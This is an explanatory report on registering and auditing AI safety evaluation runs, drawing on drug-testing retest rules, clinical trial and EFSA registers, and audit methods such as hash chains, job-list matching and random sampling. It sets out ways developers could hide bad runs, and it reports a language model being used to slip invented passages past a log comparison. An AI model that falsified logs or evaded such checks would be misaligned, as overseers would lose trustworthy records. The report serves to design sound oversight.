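Adapted to AI evaluations, the drug rule has five steps:

1. Before the first run that counts, the developer deposits the configuration, the limit, the maximum number of repeats and the way it will combine the results.
2. After each run, and if possible before seeing the score, someone checks that the right model version ran, that every item reached it and that the judge returned a readable verdict each time.
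3. If this check finds a fault in the test that could have changed the result, the testers invalidate the run, record the evidence and look for the same fault in the other runs.
4. If it finds none, the run counts. The developer may repeat it up to the declared maximum, and every repeat counts as well.
5. The developer reports the combined result, with the number of runs that counted and the number it invalidated.

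The second step differs from the FDA's procedure, in which only a failing result triggers an investigation. In safety testing, a faulty test can easily make a model look harmless. The misconfigured test described earlier, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3% for hacking knowledge, would not have triggered an investigation under the FDA's procedure.

The third step depends on distinguishing a fault in the test from a failure of the model. *EvoX* (2026), a study of the software that runs AI agents, allows a trial to be invalidated for a verified fault on the evaluation side, but keeps failures attributable to the agent in the score. Testers can set aside a run if the agent ran out of time because the server was down, but the run counts if the agent ran out of time because it kept repeating the same mistake.

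A developer should not combine the results of several runs to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because one repeatable success disproves the claim.

### Twelve runs behind one number

Suppose a developer reports that its new model gave harmful answers to 9 of 200 requests, a rate of 4.5%, below the 5% limit. The register lists twelve runs. Each full run used 200 new requests from the same pool, and the developer had not set a maximum number of repeats.

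| Run | What happened | Harmful outputs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt check, labelled as a pilot at the start | 0 of 5 | Keep, but do not count |
| 2 | Server failed, as its log confirms | 1 of 6 | Invalidate |
| 3 | Completed | 17 of 200 (8.5%) | **Count** |
| 4 | Judge was offline, and the software scored its error messages as "harmless" | 0 of 200 (0%) | Invalidate |
| 5 | Staff stopped it after seeing the scores | 9 of 80 (11.3%) | **Count** |
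| 6 | Completed. Staff suspected a network fault, but every answer had arrived intact | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | **Count** |
| 7 | Scheduled test of an earlier checkpoint | 31 of 200 (15.5%) | Keep, but do not count for the released model |
| 8 | Software loaded the wrong model version, as the identifier confirms | 22 of 200 (11.0%) | Invalidate |
| 9 | Completed by a contractor | 14 of 200 (7.0%) | **Count** |
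| 10 | Completed | 16 of 200 (8.0%) | **Count** |
| 11 | Completed. Staff thought the requests were unusually hard | 13 of 200 (6.5%) | **Count** |
| 12 | Completed and published | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | **Count** |

The developer can invalidate runs 2, 4 and 8, because someone who did not know the scores could confirm each fault. Run 4 must be invalidated even though its result was perfect. The excuses for runs 6 and 11 are not enough, because one is inconsistent with the logs and the other is a guess that staff made after seeing a bad score. Run 5 is harder to judge, since stopping a run because it is going badly tends to make the model look worse than it is. But leaving it out would reward staff for stopping it, and including it makes little difference here.

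The seven runs that count produced 93 harmful outputs from 1,280 requests, a rate of 7.3%. Without run 5 the rate is 7.0%. The 95% confidence interval for all seven runs is about 6.0% to 8.8%, so the model is almost certainly over the limit. A model with a true rate of 7.3% would pass at least one of six full runs more than half of the time, so the single pass is not surprising.

Without the register, a reader would see only the result of 9 of 200. A careful reader would calculate an interval of about 2.4% to 8.3% and see that the model might be over the limit, but would still take 4.5% as the best estimate. Learning only that there had been twelve runs would not help much, because a best-of-K correction with K = 12 would use the wrong number. Only six of the runs were full, valid tests of the released version.

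A declared maximum number of repeats would have prevented the problem. If the developer had allowed itself two repeats after a first failure, runs 5 and 6 would have used them up. Testing would have ended with 41 harmful outputs from 480 requests (8.5%), and run 12 would not have happened.

### Where drug testing is a poor guide

A drug manufacturer and the regulator agree on a specification before the manufacturer makes a batch. Laboratories must also establish that their test methods are accurate, sensitive, specific and reproducible. Many AI evaluations have neither an agreed specification nor a validated test method.

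Without a limit, no result is out of specification, and nothing obliges the developer to investigate or stop. A developer can set its own limit in advance, as in the first step of the procedure, but it may choose a lenient one. The drug rules were not fully settled either. Wolin complained that the regulations were vague, and he had to work out much of the retesting rule from the testimony of experts who disagreed. But he did not have to set the limits themselves, such as how much codeine a tablet should contain.

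The lack of validated tests is the harder problem, because testers need to know how a sound test behaves before they can call a result faulty. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports three rounds of experiments on language models used as measuring instruments. The software worked almost perfectly in all three, so a check for crashes and missing items would have found nothing wrong. But the measurements failed reliability thresholds that the researchers had set beforehand. The researchers published the failures without repeating the runs or lowering the thresholds.

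Changing the judge model raises the same difficulty. Suppose the developer in the example had decided after run 11 that its judge was too strict, and got 4.5% in run 12 by switching to a more lenient one. The developer might be right about the first judge, but it could not invalidate the earlier runs, because a disappointing score is not a documented fault. It should instead use the new judge to rescore the saved outputs of every run that counts, and publish both rates. People who do not know which judge gave which score could then check a random sample of the outputs that the two judges scored differently.

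## What compulsory study registers achieved in medicine and food safety

Rules about which runs to record help only if developers follow them. Medicine has used study registers for more than twenty years, and researchers have measured what changed as registration became compulsory. The European Union has a newer register for food-safety studies, with a different kind of penalty for leaving studies out.

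### How trial registration became compulsory

In 1997 the US Congress ordered a public register of clinical trials, which the National Library of Medicine launched as ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. Its original purpose was to tell patients with serious diseases about trials they might join, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). At first, researchers seldom used the register outside a few fields such as cancer.

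Medical journals then made registration a condition of publication. Under a 2005 rule of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, researchers who began recruiting on or after 1 July of that year had to register their trial before enrolling the first participant. Registration soon became normal, but the journals did not apply the rule strictly. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials in ten leading journals were unregistered.

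In 2007 Congress required sponsors to register most trials of drugs and medical devices, apart from the earliest small ones, and to post results. A detailed rule took effect in January 2017. Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and must normally post a summary of the results within a year of collecting the last data on its main measure.

By July 2024 the register held more than 500,000 studies. According to Califf and colleagues, the legal duty appears to cover fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023.

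### Fewer successes in large heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure used to judge the treatment. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

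Registration could explain why the share of successful trials fell from 57% to 8% (two of 25), because it makes it harder for researchers to choose the primary outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the primary outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48–56%) could have counted as successes, depending on whether the twelve include the two that succeeded anyway. That is close to the earlier rate.

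Kaplan and Irvin accept that they cannot show registration was the cause. Routine care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. New reporting standards also arrived at about the same time. The registered trials are exactly those after 2000, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of these other changes.

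The trials' primary outcomes also changed. About 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an indirect sign of health, such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a drug can improve without preventing any deaths. Only 4 of the 25 later trials did. This change explains only part of the fall in successes, because successes also fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events.

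A more serious problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before the register opened in 2000, so many were probably under way when the researchers registered them. Registration may have stopped researchers from changing the outcome measure late in those trials, but it could not have committed them to one before the trials began.

### Registered and unregistered trials from the same years

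Comparing trials from the same period avoids some of these problems. Dechartres and colleagues took 322 trials from Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence on a treatment, and compared trials within each review. They used the odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower ratio means a larger benefit. The ratio was 19% lower in trials registered late or not at all than in those registered on time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 2% higher, so chance could account for the difference.

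The study had limited power to detect a difference because researchers had registered only 74 of the 322 trials in advance. The other trials also tended to be smaller, which could make their results look better for reasons unrelated to registration.

In *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009) examined 137 reports on 25 newly approved cancer drugs and found no sign that registration made favourable results less common. The new drug did significantly better in 36 of the 54 reports (67%) from trials registered before the year of publication, and in 44 of the 83 others (53%). The gap was not statistically significant, and it shrank after they adjusted for other differences, such as the larger size of the registered trials. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* reports a similar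 finding for acupuncture, with significant results in 53% of registered trials and 56% of unregistered ones.

Rasmussen and colleagues looked only at published reports, so they could not count unpublished failed trials. They concluded that registration does not appear to reduce bias unless researchers also have to report their results in full. A register that only lists AI safety tests could fail to reduce bias for the same reason.

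### Published claims against the regulator's files

The share of positive results is a crude measure of honest reporting, because effective drugs produce positive results too. A better measure is how closely published articles match the FDA's reading of the same trials. The FDA receives trial results when a company applies to sell a drug, and publishes its reviewers' reading of them. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017) compared that reading with the published articles for heart and diabetes drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018), by an overlapping team, did the same for neurological and psychiatric drugs. Both studies compared trials from before and after the 2007 law.

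| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| **Heart and diabetes drugs** | 105 trials | 78 trials |
| Registered | 70% | 100% |
| Published | 89% | 97% |
| Published articles that agreed with the FDA's reading | 84% | 97% |
| **Neurological and psychiatric drugs** | 101 trials | 41 trials |
| Results posted on the register | 10% | 100% |
| Negative or unclear trials left unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
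| Negative or unclear trials published misleadingly | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

Published articles about the heart and diabetes drugs became more accurate, while the share of trials that FDA reviewers judged positive rose from 76% to 91%. Judging registration only by whether successes fell, as they did in Kaplan and Irvin's study, would have wrongly suggested that it had failed.

The change was larger for neurological and psychiatric drugs. Before the law, journals accurately reported only 12 of the 29 negative or unclear trials. The later figures are less certain because there were only six such trials. Even if researchers had kept leaving trials unpublished at the old rate, there would have been about an 8% chance of all six being published.

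These are also before-and-after comparisons, so the journals' rule and public pressure may have contributed to the change. They cover only drugs that the FDA approved. But they measure selective reporting directly, so they give better evidence than the heart trials do that compulsory registration and reporting can reduce it. The teams could make the comparison only because the regulator held the results whether or not the companies published them, and for most AI safety tests no outsider holds such a record.

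### When the published measure is not the registered one

Researchers can register a trial with one primary outcome and then publish a different one, which is called outcome switching. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) checked a random sample of 559 trials published between 2011 and 2015 for this.

| What Chen and colleagues found | Trials |
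|---|---|
| No registration | 4 |
| Registration only after the trial had ended | 92 |
| No clear primary outcome on the register | 74 |
| A clear outcome, but a different one in the article | 130 |
| A clear outcome that the article kept | 259 |

Only 46% of the trials therefore had a clear, timely entry and kept to it. In about half of the 130 switches, the researchers omitted the registered outcome or no longer presented it as the main one. In 40 they introduced a new one. Trials with a switched outcome reported effects about 16% larger on average, but the gap shrank to 4% when Chen and colleagues excluded trials that compared more than two groups. The frequency of switching is better established than its effect on the results. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of earlier studies, found mismatches in a median of 31% of trials, and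 *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major ones in 27% of trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals.

Researchers seldom explain why they changed an outcome, though they may have good reasons. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found 23 outcome switches among 101 trials, and none of the 23 articles mentioned the change. Of the 16 switches whose effect could be judged, 6 favoured a significant result.

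Journal editors could have caught many of these switches by reading the public register. For AI evaluations, someone would need the specific job of comparing the deposited plans with the model report. The plans would also have to specify the judge model and the categories of requests, since a measure such as "rate of harmful outputs" leaves both open.

### Missing results and rare penalties

The FDA reported in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely required to report results still had none on the register. On 30 March it sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily.

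The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day and the loss of federal research funding, but the FDA has rarely taken formal steps toward either penalty. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, by the lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026), reports that by April 2026 the agency had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021. The small number of formal notices may partly reflect success, since Califf and colleagues say that the notices have worked very well for the trials concerned. But three of the four wrote as FDA officials and were defending the agency's record.

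The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold think concealment is less common than missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. The FDA's figures cannot settle this because they do not show how many of the missing results were unfavourable. But the agency can use the register to see which trials to ask about.

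Sponsors were much more likely to post results from trials that supported a successful application to sell a drug. After the 2007 law, they posted results for all 41 such trials in neurology and psychiatry and for 90% of those in heart disease and diabetes. Companies have a strong reason to obey the FDA's rules while it is deciding on their product. But these trials also had mostly favorable results, so the approval process may not fully explain the high posting rates.

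*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,091 trials. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance, and reported results in some form within two years for 58% and within five years for 81%. The law required results from only 92 of the trials, and California universities were responsible for overdue reports on just 2 of those. The legal duty may have improved reporting, although the trials it covered probably differed from the rest in other ways.

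### The European register of food-safety studies

In the European Union, a company must submit safety studies to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) before selling certain products, such as a new food additive. The company could commission several studies and submit only the reassuring ones. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) added Article 32b to EU food law to prevent this.

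Under that article, a company must notify EFSA "without delay" of any study it commissions or carries out to support an application. The notice gives the study's title and scope, the laboratory, the start date and the planned completion date. If the laboratory is in the EU, it must send its own notice and name the company, so the company could hide a study only if the laboratory also broke the rules.

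A notice contains no results. It is similar to an entry in a simple list of tests, but EFSA can use it to check the later application. EFSA checks whether the company had notified the studies it submits or can justify an omission, and it publishes the notices once it has accepted the application as valid. A company that leaves something out without a valid reason faces a delay:

| What is missing | What happens |
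|---|---|
| Notice of a study that the application relies on | The application is inadmissible. The company can notify the study and reapply, but EFSA starts checking the new application only six months after the notice. |
| A notified study that the application leaves out | The application is inadmissible. The company can reapply with all the notified studies, but EFSA starts checking only six months after receiving them. |
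| A notified study, or part of one, that EFSA finds missing during its assessment | EFSA's deadline stops running until six months after it receives all the data. |

The first penalty gives companies a reason to notify studies before they know the results, since they may want to use those studies later. The second discourages them from dropping a study if the results are bad. Together, the penalties could stop a company from notifying three studies of an additive and submitting only the best one.

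The register has gaps. Laboratories outside the EU have to send notices only if an agreement with their country requires it, so a company could commission a study abroad, notify nobody and discard a bad result. EFSA also publishes notices only after it receives an application, so if a company gives up on a product because of an alarming study, the public may never learn that the study took place.

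The rules are stricter when a company wants to renew an approval. Article 32c requires the company to describe the studies it plans to do and how it will do them. EFSA then consults the public and advises the company on the design. This is close to preregistration with outside review, though the company does not have to follow the advice.

It is unclear how much Article 32b has reduced selective submission. Counting rejected applications would not answer this, because few rejections could mean either that companies comply or that nobody notices the missing studies. The European Parliament and Council nevertheless included a similar duty for chemicals in *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025). The duty will apply from 2 November 2027, according to CIRS Group's *EU to establish unified chemicals data platform by 2029*. Their decision shows support for the approach but is not evidence that the food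 register works.

### What carries over to AI

The medical evidence mostly concerns two kinds of selective reporting: leaving out whole studies and changing the outcome measure. AI developers could do both, so the evidence supports requiring them to list their tests, fix a plan in advance and report the results. There is little medical evidence on best-of-K selection, which means running a test several times and reporting only the best result. Secretly repeating a large trial twenty times would be prohibitively expensive, and trial registers were not designed to detect it. The rules on retesting in drug laboratories are more relevant to repeated runs.

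AI evaluation runs are also far cheaper and more numerous than clinical trials. Each of the heart trials cost more than $500,000 a year, and registering a trial is mostly free, so registration added little to the total. An AI evaluation run may cost pennies, which is less than the cost of the few minutes someone would spend describing it.

By mid-2024, ClinicalTrials.gov had accumulated half a million studies over about 24 years, or fewer than 60 a day worldwide. An AI developer that ran 50 safety tests ten times on each of 20 checkpoints would produce 10,000 runs for one model, and 50 such models would produce as many entries as the entire medical register. ClinicalTrials.gov staff review its entries, but reviewers of AI runs would have to concentrate on those behind published claims.

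The most important difference is that medical researchers and food companies have to get past other organisations, which can insist on registration. AI developers face few such checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Its part in medicine or food safety | Who could play that part for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Has to approve a trial before it starts and can ask for registration | An internal review team, or software that blocks unregistered tests | The developer controls both |
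| Journal | Can refuse to publish an unregistered trial | Standards bodies or customers that refuse to rely on unregistered results | Developers publish their own model reports |
| Market approval | The FDA or EFSA examines the evidence before a product goes on sale | A regulator, or a government department that buys AI systems | Most developers can release a model without anyone's approval |
| Laboratory | Tells EFSA about the studies it carries out | Outside evaluators, such as Gray Swan | Nobody outside the company witnesses in-house tests |

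Market approval looks like the most useful of the four. Sponsors posted nearly all the results for drugs that the FDA approved, whereas many trials covered by the journals' rule were registered late or not at all. Until a regulator has similar power over AI models, large buyers are the nearest substitute. A health ministry could refuse to consider any safety result unless the developer had registered the run before it started and disclosed every other run of the same test. That requirement would affect only developers that want the ministry's contract.

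Outside evaluators could start reporting sooner, because a law or contract could require them to notify a registry of each test they carry out for a developer. The registry could then compare these notices with the developer's entries, as EFSA can with notices from laboratories. This check would cover only a small part of the record, because developers run most of their safety tests themselves.

The EU's penalty, a six-month delay, would probably be more effective against a large AI company than the American fine of $10,000 a day. The fine comes to $3.65 million a year, which such a company could easily afford. A delay would hurt it far more, because its competitors would release new models in the meantime. But a delay would be a harsh penalty for a clerical mistake, so an AI rule would need an exception like the EU's for omissions with a valid justification. The delay would also work only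 if the developer needed permission to release a model.

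## How a registry can be gamed and how its completeness can be checked

A penalty for leaving out runs works only if somebody notices that they are missing. A dishonest developer could carry out twenty runs, register one and declare that there were no others, and nothing in the registry would reveal the omission. To catch it, an auditor needs a second source of information about what the developer ran, one that the developer cannot edit.

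### Six ways to hide a run

Staff do not have to delete anything to keep a bad result out of sight. Each of these methods leaves different traces:

| Evasion | What could expose it | When it would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Staff run the test on machines that the registry's software does not cover | Job lists and bills that show the model running there | The auditor receives lists only for the registered machines |
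| Staff label the test as debugging or exploration | Saved prompts that match the real test | Staff reword the prompts or save no outputs |
| Staff search informally and register only the winning configuration | Jobs dated before the registration, or the staff themselves | The search used a similar model outside the registry's scope |
| Staff describe runs too vaguely for anyone to compare them | Compulsory hashes of the model, prompts and judge instructions | The auditor cannot open the files behind the hashes |
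| Staff bury a bad run under thousands of trivial entries | A search by model version and test | Staff filed the run under another test's name |
| A contractor runs the test and reports only good results | The contractor's own notices, contracts and invoices | The contractor helps to conceal the run |

Informal searching before registration is especially hard to police because it looks like ordinary development. A compulsory pilot history would help only if staff filled it in honestly. Statistics cannot settle whether it happened either. Yang and Chen stress that a lead's failing their check for hidden selection does not prove that the company did any hidden testing.

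Developers can also search for favorable results across many versions of a model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, that a developer keeps a range of checkpoints, research models, previews for partners and versions for particular customers. An auditor who examines only the released model could miss tests on a closely related one. The registry should therefore cover every version that shares most of its training with the released model.

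A developer can easily hide a run among the many others in a large registry. At one minute each, reading 10,000 entries would take more than four working weeks. Software can pick out the relevant entries in seconds, but only if the developer has labelled them correctly.

### Automatic entries

The simplest protection is to have the testing software create the registry entry, so that staff cannot forget to register a run or wait for its score before deciding whether to. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, already writes a log for every evaluation, according to the institute's *Log Files*. The log also marks each run as started, successful, cancelled or failed, so an abandoned run stays visible.

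Researchers control these logs, which were designed to help them. By default, the logs are saved in a folder on the user's computer, and the user can choose another folder. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists commands that remove samples from a finished run's score or count them as empty attempts. Researchers may need both for legitimate corrections. A registry would have to receive its own copy of the log when the run starts and another when it ends, before anyone could make such changes.

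The software used for *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* recorded every request before sending it and again after the reply. An interrupted run could resume only if its log matched the beginning of the plan the researchers had fixed beforehand.

Automatic records can also have unintended gaps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the records kept by agent software, the programs that let a language model use tools. One widely used program, SWE-agent, rejected replies in which the model requested several tools at once, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record looked complete but lacked tool requests that the model had made.

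### What a tamper-evident log proves

A hash chain can reveal changes to existing entries. The software computes a hash of the first entry and copies it into the second. It then hashes the second entry, including the copied hash, and puts the result into the third, and so on. If someone changes a score in the second entry, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in the third. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that recomputes the whole chain and reports the first mismatch.

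A developer that controls a hash-chained log can still delete the last ten entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain, or rewrite everything after a certain entry and recompute the hashes. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity checks for AI agents, explains that a second party can guard against this by keeping the latest hash and the number of entries. If the developer sent these to an outsider every evening, it could not alter yesterday's entries unnoticed, though it could still rewrite today's until that evening.

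A tamper-evident log proves that nobody altered the entries, but not that staff entered every run. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for such logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Dai and colleagues tested this limit by adding a hash chain to the coding program aider and making the program write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times because the program had computed the hashes from the false records.

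Zhao (2026) proves the general point in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. Applied to a registry, the argument compares a history in which a developer carries out six runs and logs them all with one in which it carries out seven and leaves out the worst. The log, its signatures and any outside copies of its hashes are identical in both. Someone who sees only these must reach the same verdict in both cases, so they can never soundly conclude that the log is complete. A single reliable outside record of the seventh run would be enough to prove the log incomplete.

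Reading the log more carefully would not help. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether aider's records were faithful. One model rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest records, and the other rejected 8 of 14 and 11 of 14, so they could not tell the two kinds apart.

A second record, kept outside the program, worked much better. It logged the messages between the program and the model, and the processes the program started. Comparing it with aider's own records exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a later test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before the runs. They found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and had no false alarms among 84 untouched records. The experiment concerned messages missing from a run, but an auditor can look for missing runs in the same way.

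The second record is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 requests and replies, and all matched. When a developer tests its own model in its own data centre, it is also the provider, so it could hold every copy.

### Comparison with computing records

Financial auditors face the same problem when a company leaves transactions out of its books. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, warns in *AS 2315* that checking recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales should start from another source, such as shipping documents, and check whether each shipment appears in the books.

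For AI evaluations, the best equivalent is the list of jobs that a data centre's scheduling software creates when someone starts work on its machines. An auditor could use it in five steps:

1. Obtain the list directly from the people who run the machines, for the whole period that the registry covers.
2. Pick out the jobs that loaded a model within the registry's scope.
3. Match each of these jobs to a registry entry by model version, start time and length.
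4. Ask the developer to explain every unmatched job, and check the explanation against saved files.
5. Look for registry entries without a job, which staff may have invented or run elsewhere.

Each entry should match only one job, because otherwise a developer could present one registered run as the explanation for two jobs. Dai and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked a language model to get invented passages past their comparison. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the comparison checked only whether the sentence had occurred. After they allowed each genuine sentence to count only once, the next 50 attempts failed.

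A job list does not identify tests that an employee runs by typing requests into the ordinary product, because it shows only that the product was running. The auditor would need the log of requests to find those tests among the customers' conversations. Bills are even less detailed, but an outside company issues them, so they can reveal a rented machine or a contractor that the developer did not mention.

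*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a company could prove that it had not secretly trained a large model, by showing that its declared work used up its data centres' whole capacity. This method would not reveal a single unregistered evaluation run, because the totals are imprecise. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a company declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

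That discrepancy could hide millions of evaluation runs. Suppose a model needs two trillion operations per token and a run has 200 requests of 1,000 tokens each. The run takes 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so more than 12 million such runs would fit within the discrepancy. Runs with much larger token budgets would be easier to detect, but the auditor would still need a list of individual jobs.

### Random inspection

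An auditor who cannot check every job can check a random sample. If a share *q* of the jobs has no registry entry and the auditor draws *n* jobs from a much longer list, then

$$\text{chance of finding at least one} = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If 2% of the runs are missing, 150 checks find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%.

| Share of runs missing | 150 jobs checked | 500 jobs checked |
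|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 78% | 99% |
| 2% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A clean sample of 150 is therefore good evidence against widespread omission, but a developer may need to hide only a few runs. In the earlier example of twelve runs, six valid results were worse than the published one. If the developer had carried out 10,000 runs and hidden those six, 150 random checks would find at least one of them only 9% of the time. The auditor would have to check about 3,900 jobs to raise that to 95%.

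Starting from the published claim would be more efficient. The auditor could check every job that ran the released version on the test in question, perhaps a few dozen. A random sample of the remaining jobs would then show whether staff had filed relevant runs under other names.

All these calculations assume that the developer cannot edit the job list. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs are missing from the registry, and staff delete the same 200 jobs from the list. The remaining 9,800 jobs all have entries, so the auditor will find nothing, however large the sample. If staff fail to delete 20 of the 200, an auditor who samples 150 jobs will find at least one of the 20 about a quarter of the time. A cloud company's list is safer because the developer cannot alter it. A developer with its own data centre could send each day's list, or at least its hash, to an outsider. That would stop staff from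 deleting jobs later, but not from keeping a job off the list when it runs.

The developer must not choose which jobs on the list are checked. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a procedure for private datasets that would also suit job lists. The owner first sends hashes of all the items to several independent servers. Seconds later, a public network produces a random number that nobody could have predicted, and this number determines which items the owner must reveal.

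The servers also accept only one list under each agreed name, because the owner could otherwise draw several samples and show the cleanest, which would be best-of-K selection applied to the audit. In one of the paper's examples, the auditor checks 100 of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. The owner escapes detection 35% of the time with one draw, but 88% of the time if it can choose among five. Karamuk and colleagues' method guarantees only a fair sample of the list that the owner submits, so an auditor still has to establish that the list is complete.

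### Reports from staff

Employees may know about unrecorded runs, or why a colleague called a failed test "debugging". In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider six ways to check compliance with rules on AI, including whistleblower programmes. They rate these programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal those people are.

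One person can carry out a small evaluation run in an afternoon and tell nobody, so staff reports are less dependable for evaluations than for the computing projects that Baker and colleagues have in mind, which use thousands of chips for months. A company-wide practice of testing outside the registry would involve many more people. Interviewers could ask each of them whether anyone had told them to use an unregistered machine or to try a test before entering it. Staff would need a way to answer outside their chain of command and protection against dismissal.

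### Tests inside secure hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the result itself verifiable by running the test in a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions and scoring software. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, software and questions. The statement goes into a public log. Neither side can see what the other loaded, and the developer cannot substitute a safer model without changing the model's hash.

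Schnabl and colleagues' prototype tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model. Running the test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, and was about a hundred times slower. They expect that newer secure chips could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal price. Very large models would remain difficult to test because they do not fit on one chip. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

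*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a less demanding way to check how a model was trained and evaluated. The trainer records fingerprints of the model's behaviour along the way, and a verifier occasionally demands a replay of part of the work. A trainer who faked the record would risk failing one of these checks.

Both methods can show that a reported run was genuine, but they cannot rule out earlier runs elsewhere. A developer could test twenty configurations on ordinary machines, then run only the best one on the secure hardware. The method is therefore most useful for a confirmatory run on questions the developer has never seen.

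### What auditors could verify

Combining these checks requires access that companies seldom give outsiders. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each with deeper access than the last. Applied to a registry, they would allow the following:

| Level | Access | What auditors could find | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks of testing several model versions, with some internal documents | Published scores that a fresh test contradicts | Any deliberate concealment |
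| 2. Moderate | Months of work with samples of test logs, computing records and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results in the areas they sample | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years, with detailed logs and the right to examine anything | Most concealment | Tampered monitoring and collusion between several parties |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks of the hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

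At the second level, auditors would also repeat some of the company's own evaluations to confirm that staff had run them as described. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues add random checks of logs, comparison with computing records and rewards for whistleblowers. If a company refused access without a good reason, for example to its job list, auditors would count that against it.

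These descriptions are expectations, since nobody has yet carried out audits at the upper levels. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be achievable by mid-2026. They called the third at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible at the time, though research might make both possible in 2027. They estimated that an audit would cost $300,000–600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels.

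### Fraud and half-conscious selection

Auditors at the second level assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. This is a serious weakness against fraud, but selective reporting often involves no plan to deceive. A researcher may repeat a run after a bad score, and by the time the company writes its report, the first run may seem like a false start not worth mentioning.

A registry should work well against this kind of selection. If software registers each run before its score exists, a researcher would have to knowingly break a rule to leave one out. Nobody will have edited the job list to hide the omission, so even a simple comparison of that list with the registry should reveal it. The accidental omissions in *Hearsay* support this view. The study found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. Comparing two records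 was enough to find them. The study did not test whether people select less when they know that a registry exists.

Deliberate fraud is harder to conceal when there are more runs to hide. To hide hundreds of runs, a developer would have to keep the registry, job lists, request logs and bills consistent and rely on everyone involved to stay silent, and one forgotten record could prove that it had lied. A handful of cheap runs on an unlisted machine would be much easier to hide, and may be enough to get a model with a harmful-output rate of 8% past a 5% limit.

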